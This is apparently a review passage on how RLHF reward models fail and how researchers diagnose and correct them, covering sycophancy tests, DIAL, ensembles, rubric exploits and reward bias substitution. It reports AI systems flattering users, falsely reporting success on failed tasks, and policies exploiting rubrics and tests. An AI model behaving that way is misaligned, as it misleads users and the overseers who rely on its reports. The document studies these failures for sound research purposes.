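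Even people with relevant training often miss AI errors. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees detected AI errors with 55% accuracy overall and 44.2% in complex clinical cases. Having an assistant can also make people check less. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes research in which people who had access to AI did less fact-checking of medical answers and performed worse.

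Adding an explanation does not reliably solve the problem. Several studies reviewed in *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) found that explanations make people agree with an AI model more often whether or not it is right. Showing the model's confidence does not seem to be enough either. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people still could not tell which answers with the same confidence score were wrong.

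This also limits what developers can learn from feedback, since a thumbs-up on a persuasive but false answer about drug interactions shows only that the user believed it.

### Working out the cause from visible signs

A user who suspects sycophancy can run simple tests. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who posed as a different person, changed how they framed a question, or compared the answers with books, web searches and other assistants. For example, someone who wants an honest opinion of a poem can submit it once as their own and once as a stranger's, in separate chats with memory switched off. Each version needs several attempts because answers vary by chance.

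If the praise is much weaker for the stranger's poem, the assistant is responding to who wrote it. This does not prove that raters caused the problem, because the system prompt might ask for encouragement, or the model might have learned from pretraining text that people are polite to authors. To narrow down the cause, a developer can remove the system prompt, compare versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, and check how the reward model scores an honest and a flattering reply to the same poem. For conversations, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers eight items that people or language models can rate from 1 to 5, so developers can compare versions on the same measure.

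If the reward model does score flattering replies higher than honest ones, the developer can ask independent people to compare the same replies. If they also prefer the flattering ones, rater bias is the likelier cause. If they prefer the honest ones, the reward model may have extrapolated badly, or its original raters may have had different tastes. The table lists similar tests for other signs, though most of the tests need access that only the developer has.

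| Visible sign | Failure it would suggest | Rival explanation | Test to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant takes the user's side in a quarrel | Rater bias towards agreement | The user is right | Describe the same quarrel from the other person's side and see whether the verdict changes |
| It abandons a correct answer when challenged | Rater bias towards agreement | The challenge contained a good argument | Challenge correct and incorrect answers without giving any reason |
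| Simple answers arrive with headings, lists and emoticons | Rater bias towards formatting | The structure helps readers | Give people either a list or plain paragraphs with the same content, then test what they understood |
| The same odd word turns up in unrelated answers | A reward for that word in one setting, which the policy carried into others | The word was common in pretraining text or the system prompt | Score pairs that differ only in that word, and count it before and after reinforcement learning |
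| Specialist answers are confident but wrong | Extrapolation error in a field that nobody rated | The policy lacks the knowledge, and its training rewarded guessing | Have the reward model score known right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance in that field |
| Answers are good in English but poor in another language | Extrapolation error in unrated languages | The base model knows the other language less well | Have the reward model compare checked translations of good and bad answers, and test the base model separately |
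| The assistant reports success when a task has failed | Rater bias, because raters saw only the final report | A tool failed without sending an error message | Repeat the task with a visible error, then have some raters see the full log and others only the report |

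## Tests of corrections

A developer who has traced a fault to extrapolation error or rater bias can try to correct the reward model, the ratings or the source of the reward. Many corrections raise accuracy on some test, but hardly any researchers have tried them on a subject that nobody rated. A strict test would use ratings that leave out a whole subject, a starting model with no preference training on that subject, and reliable labels for checking the result. Most experiments change only the language, the style or the source of the responses.

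### Preserving what the language model learned

Because a reward model's scoring layer starts with random weights, early training steps can distort the features that the language model learned in pretraining. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore kept the original word-predicting layer next to the scoring layer and trained both:

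loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

In the version that worked best, the text loss is low when the model gives high probability to the responses that raters chose, so the internal states must stay useful for writing as well as scoring. Le and colleagues' anchoring has the same aim but penalises changes in those states directly.

The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. The last two columns show accuracy on other prompts and responses.

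| Reward model | Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| With text loss | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| With text loss | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

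The text loss helped more on the new tests than on familiar data, and it required neither extra ratings nor extra models. Freezing the pretrained features gave the lowest accuracy in all three columns, so a reward model needs to change them. The text loss also reduced over-optimisation. When Yang and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models to choose from up to 405 responses, a separate "gold" reward model scored the chosen responses about 1.5 points above the starting level with the text loss, compared with 0.5 without it.

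All three datasets contain general requests to an assistant, so this is not a test in an unrated domain. Results on RewardBench's reasoning pairs were also erratic. With 400,000 training pairs, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 65.3% without the text loss and 65.2% with it, while a simpler method that discourages overconfident predictions reached 77.4%.

### Matching an unrated domain to a rated one

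Developers often have plenty of text from a domain but no ratings for it. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) use this text in a method called DIAL. Their reward model consists of a language model, a scoring layer and a small network called a critic, which learns to measure how far the language model's internal states for unrated text are from those for rated text. Training adjusts the language model to shrink that distance while the scoring layer learns from the rated pairs. If training succeeds, the scoring layer receives similar internal states for both kinds of text.

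Wu and Choudhury prove that

error on the unrated domain ≤ error on the rated domain + (K/2) × W

where K limits how quickly the score can change from one text to another. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move the rated texts to make them match the unrated ones.

The tests of DIAL covered four shifts, again used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and included the text loss for comparison. The first three rows of the table show accuracy averaged over several subsets, and the last row shows the rank correlation with human grades.

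| Rated material → unrated material | Ordinary | With text loss | DIAL | Trained on the missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 61% | 66% | 66% |
| Formal rewrites → original Reddit posts | 67% | 65% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten safety examples → the full dataset | 84% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Fragments of student arguments → whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

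The text loss lowered accuracy in three of the four cases, so Yang and colleagues' gains may not carry over to other data. DIAL matched a reward model trained on the missing ratings when the language changed. But on essays, the largest change in the task, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap.

None of the four tests moves from one subject to another, for example from recipes to tax law. Wu and Choudhury used new languages that had no ratings, but they machine-translated the questions and answers from the same three Reddit forums that supplied the English ratings. The essays and the fragments were both students' arguments.

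DIAL can also match the wrong things. Suppose a reward model learns from ratings to pick the one vegetable among fruits, and then has to pick the one fruit among vegetables. Wu and Choudhury point out that training could place fruits in one task next to vegetables in the other and still teach the rule "not fruit". The bound does not prevent this, because W measures the distance between the texts, while training shrinks the distance between their internal representations. Without labels, nothing ensures that good answers end up near good answers. In an easier version of the task, with five groups of food, DIAL did learn to pick the odd one out, while an ordinary reward model often did no better than chance.

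The method needs thousands of unrated texts, and its adversarial training can be unstable, but a developer can repeat it as the policy changes. Wu and Choudhury sampled new responses after each round of PPO and matched them to the rated ones without collecting more ratings. The policy learned more quickly which potentially harmful requests to comply with and which to refuse, but they tested this on only one dataset.

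### Why ensembles share their mistakes

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by averaging them. If one model overrates a strange response, the other models' scores may offset the error.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different an ensemble's members need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same ratings. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of scores, so they added a small penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Without it, one member's scores might all be 10 points higher than another's, and taking the lowest or middle score would make no sense.

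Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on familiar pairs, but two models with different pretraining chose different responses from a sample of 16 more than half the time. As the theory predicts, the ratings did not determine the models' scores on other responses.

These differences made ensembles useful. When the largest reward models were used to choose among summaries of Reddit posts, a single model's choice beat an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretrained model and 90% for an ensemble of separately pretrained models. A still larger reward model trained on the same ratings judged these comparisons. An AI judge without access to the ratings also favoured ensembles, but its judgments showed more over-optimisation in policies trained with reinforcement learning, so an evaluator trained on the same ratings can miss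 some over-optimisation.

Some faults persisted with every ensemble of reward models. Lists appeared in about 8% of both chosen and rejected responses in the helpfulness data, but in roughly half of the trained policy's responses. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

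A little algebra shows why averaging did not help. Each member's error on a response consists of a part s that all members share and a part of its own, with standard deviation v. The average of k members has the error

s + an individual part with standard deviation v/√k

Suppose every reward model in an ensemble overrates lists by 1 point, and each model also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to about 0.22 points but leaves the shared 1-point error unchanged. Subtracting points when the models disagree also does little to correct the shared error, because the models all overrate lists by the same amount.

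The members of an ensemble share errors for several reasons. Members trained on the same ratings learn any bias in them, and even when the ratings are correct, every member can extend the same trend too far. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well when two answers are hard to rank but underestimate it for responses far from the training data. Pretraining the members separately doesn't remove this problem, because they still have the same design and learned from the same kind of text.

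An ensemble of five reward models takes five times as much compute to run as a single model, and the best version also needs five pretraining runs. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less compute, such as several scoring layers on one shared network, or one reward model whose weights are an average of several others'. These usually start from a single pretrained model, so they lose the variety between pretraining runs, which helped most. Eisenstein and colleagues used the same tasks throughout, so the shift came from optimisation rather than an unrated domain.

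### Reward models that reason or follow rubrics

The clearest test on a new subject used a generative reward model. *RM-OPD* trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to predict which of two responses was better, first on maths alone, then with code and safety added.

| Training subjects | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Maths | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
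| Maths and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Maths, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training on maths alone raised accuracy on code by 4.8 points and lowered it on safety by 3 points. Code and proofs both have steps to check, whereas a safety judgement depends on whether to help at all. This is close to a strict test, although the model could already judge code well before the training.

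On creative writing, which was outside all three subjects, the results depended on the test format. A model that combined a specialist for each subject picked the best response 5.3 points more often than a model trained on everything at once, but it was 2.8 points less accurate on pairs of responses. Giving the specialists written criteria while they taught the combined model raised its accuracy by 1.7 points. It also lengthened the average judgement from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens, which made the model more expensive to run.

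Model-written rubrics can replace human ratings. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on open-ended medical tasks in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. Before training on a task, they had one model write both a useless answer designed to satisfy the rubric and an honest answer written without seeing it. They counted the rubric as exploitable if the honest answer did not outscore the useless one by at least 0.20. Nearly 99% of the generated tasks failed this demanding check.

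To repair a rubric, a model proposes new criteria, and the system keeps only those that score the honest answer above the useless one. In one example, about an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat, the rubric had missed a miscalculated stroke risk and an unjustified drug dose. Once the rubric included criteria for these errors, the average reward for the policy's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48. However, after the first repair, the model found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

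Training with repaired rubrics produced policies that did better in subjects they were not trained on. Training a 27-billion-parameter policy only on medical tasks with repaired rubrics raised its score on 550 difficult finance and legal tasks from 18.9% to 25.5%, while training with unrepaired rubrics added only 1.2 points. On 40 reports in science, finance and consulting, the gains were 8.0 points with repaired rubrics and 4.7 points with unrepaired ones. Experts wrote the rubrics for both tests.

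This shows that the policy's skills transferred, but not that a reward model judged an unrated domain well, because the medical rubrics were never used to score legal answers. The AI models that wrote and applied the rubrics had also undergone preference training, and their developers have not published which subjects that training covered.

### Estimating each rater's bias

If some raters favour long answers more than others do, a developer can try to estimate each person's bias and subtract it. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

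P(rater k prefers A) = σ( r(A) − r(B) + θₖ(δ_A − δ_B) )

Here δ is 1 if a response has a named attribute, such as being long, and 0 otherwise, and θₖ is the extra credit rater k gives for that attribute. Training adjusts θₖ along with the policy, so the bias term can explain some choices that would otherwise count as evidence of quality.

Ratings alone cannot show how much of a preference is bias. Suppose one rater gives an answer 0.9 points of credit for being longer than an otherwise equal answer, and another rater gives it 0.1. If the extra length is worth nothing, their biases are 0.9 and 0.1; if it is worth 0.5 points, their biases are 0.4 and −0.4. The raters would make the same choices in either case. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the difference between raters' biases, 0.8 here, can be determined from the ratings, but the part of the bias they share cannot.

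With β at 0.1, treating the 0.5 points as quality multiplies the odds of a long answer by e⁵, or about 148. By default, BA-DPO instead treats the shared part as bias and leaves long answers about as common as they were before training. A developer who believes that longer answers are better has to set a different target.

Ferrara and colleagues first tested BA-DPO with simulated raters who favoured answers signed with certain names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind of signature from 50% to 96%, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift. With ratings from 227 real people, BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in answer length that DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality.

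The extra computation is negligible, but the developer has to specify the attribute in advance. When the signatures suggested both gender and race, correcting for only one removed only part of that bias and left the other in place. Estimating individual biases also requires rater identities, which few public datasets include, though a simpler version uses one number for all raters. The experiments used ordinary preference data and did not test an unrated domain.

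### Helping raters find errors

No adjustment can correct an error that every rater missed, but a critique written by an AI model may help a rater notice it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models that point out problems in code. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time, and the models found more bugs than paid reviewers did.

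The critics also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". Most of those tasks did not involve code, so the critics were working outside the subject they were trained on. This is good evidence that critiques can help find errors in unfamiliar domains, but it does not show how much more accurate a reward model becomes when it learns from the corrected ratings.

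Critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to reject a correct answer. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, but they had to spend time checking each critique. Training critics on human preferences is also risky because people may prefer a convincing critique to an accurate one. Newer generative reward models also write critiques, but they use them to judge answers themselves instead of helping a person do so.

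### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

Even a correction that removes exactly the bias it targets can change other behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. It happens because features occur together in a policy's responses, so a reward for one feature also affects the others.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each standard deviation of extra length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of extra confidence. Longer answers contain more hedges, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 in the policy's responses. If both are normally distributed and β is 1, ideal training changes each feature by its own weight plus the correlation times the other feature's weight.

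| | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 1 | 0.5 | +0.75 | 0 |
| After the correction | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 |

Before the correction, the reward for length encouraged hedging, which cancelled the effect of the reward for confidence. Once the correction removes the reward for length, the policy becomes overconfident, even though the weight on confidence has not changed. An auditor who checks the two weights on a fixed dataset would conclude that the correction had fully succeeded.

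The outcome depends on the policy. If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the policy's responses, confidence would rise by 0.5 with or without the correction, so the correction would have no side effect. Lamparth and colleagues use the same idea in their proof, keeping the reward model, the correction and the audit data fixed and changing only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the correction succeeds without a side effect, succeeds with one, shifts the bias, or reduces true quality without shifting the bias. Every audit score is identical in all four cases.

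To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted a fixed number of points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
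| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

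It is less clear whether one bias replaced another. The penalty was fixed rather than estimated from this reward model's preference for length, so it may have been too strong. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, and some of that drop in accuracy may come from forcing answers to be short. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues then used best-of-n to retest two published length corrections on five reward models. The first adjusts scores according to response length. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But that figure combines responses to different prompts, while best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger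 than their original length bias, whether that had been for or against longer answers. On school maths problems, all five favoured longer answers. The second correction, from Fein and colleagues, still improved quality for four of the five reward models.

Other pairs of features could interact in the same way. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty might therefore increase sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment. A correlation between two features does not prove that correcting one will increase the other.

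Of the 30 published corrections in their review, five reduced true quality in at least one setting. Another 12 improved the quality of the policy's own responses, which was not measured for the other 13. Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterexamples for jargon and vagueness to training data, and these would need the same check on responses from a trained policy. Even then, a developer can rule out side effects only on the features that were measured. None of these experiments tested an unrated domain.

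### Replacing human ratings

AI graders learned from human writing and often from human preferences, so they share some human biases.

| Tendency | Human raters | AI graders |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring agreement | Weak in ordinary ratings, absent in controlled pairs | Strong in the same controlled pairs |
| Favouring longer or more detailed answers | Common in ordinary ratings, reversed in controlled pairs | GPT-4 favoured detail, sometimes more than people did |
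| Overlooking errors | Common among crowdworkers | In a third of the exploits that Dai and colleagues analysed, wrong or unsafe content cost nothing because no criterion mentioned it |
| Favouring the first or second answer | Researchers randomise the order as a precaution | Researchers often run both orders and combine the verdicts |

The evidence is strongest for agreement, where AI graders seem worse than people. Crowdworkers missed errors because they hurried or could not check a claim, while the AI grader missed them because the list it followed left them out. A better list would help the AI grader but not a hurried person.

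An AI grader may agree with people only because it shares their bias, just as raters may agree with one another because they share a bias. Similarly, a model used to test a policy may share the errors of the model that trained it if both are of the same kind. Dai and colleagues regraded their medical results with a second judge and found the same ordering, but both judges were GPT models.

A verifiable reward avoids raters' tastes, because a unit test gives the same result whether a program is polite or rude. It also needs no ratings from the domain, so it cannot make a reward model's extrapolation errors. It can still reward the wrong thing, such as the tangled, incorrect programs that passed Wen and colleagues' simple tests.

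The greater limitation is that programs can only partly check many tasks. For example, a program can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists and is quoted accurately, but not that it supports the argument. To reward that support, a developer still needs a lawyer's judgement or a model that imitates it.
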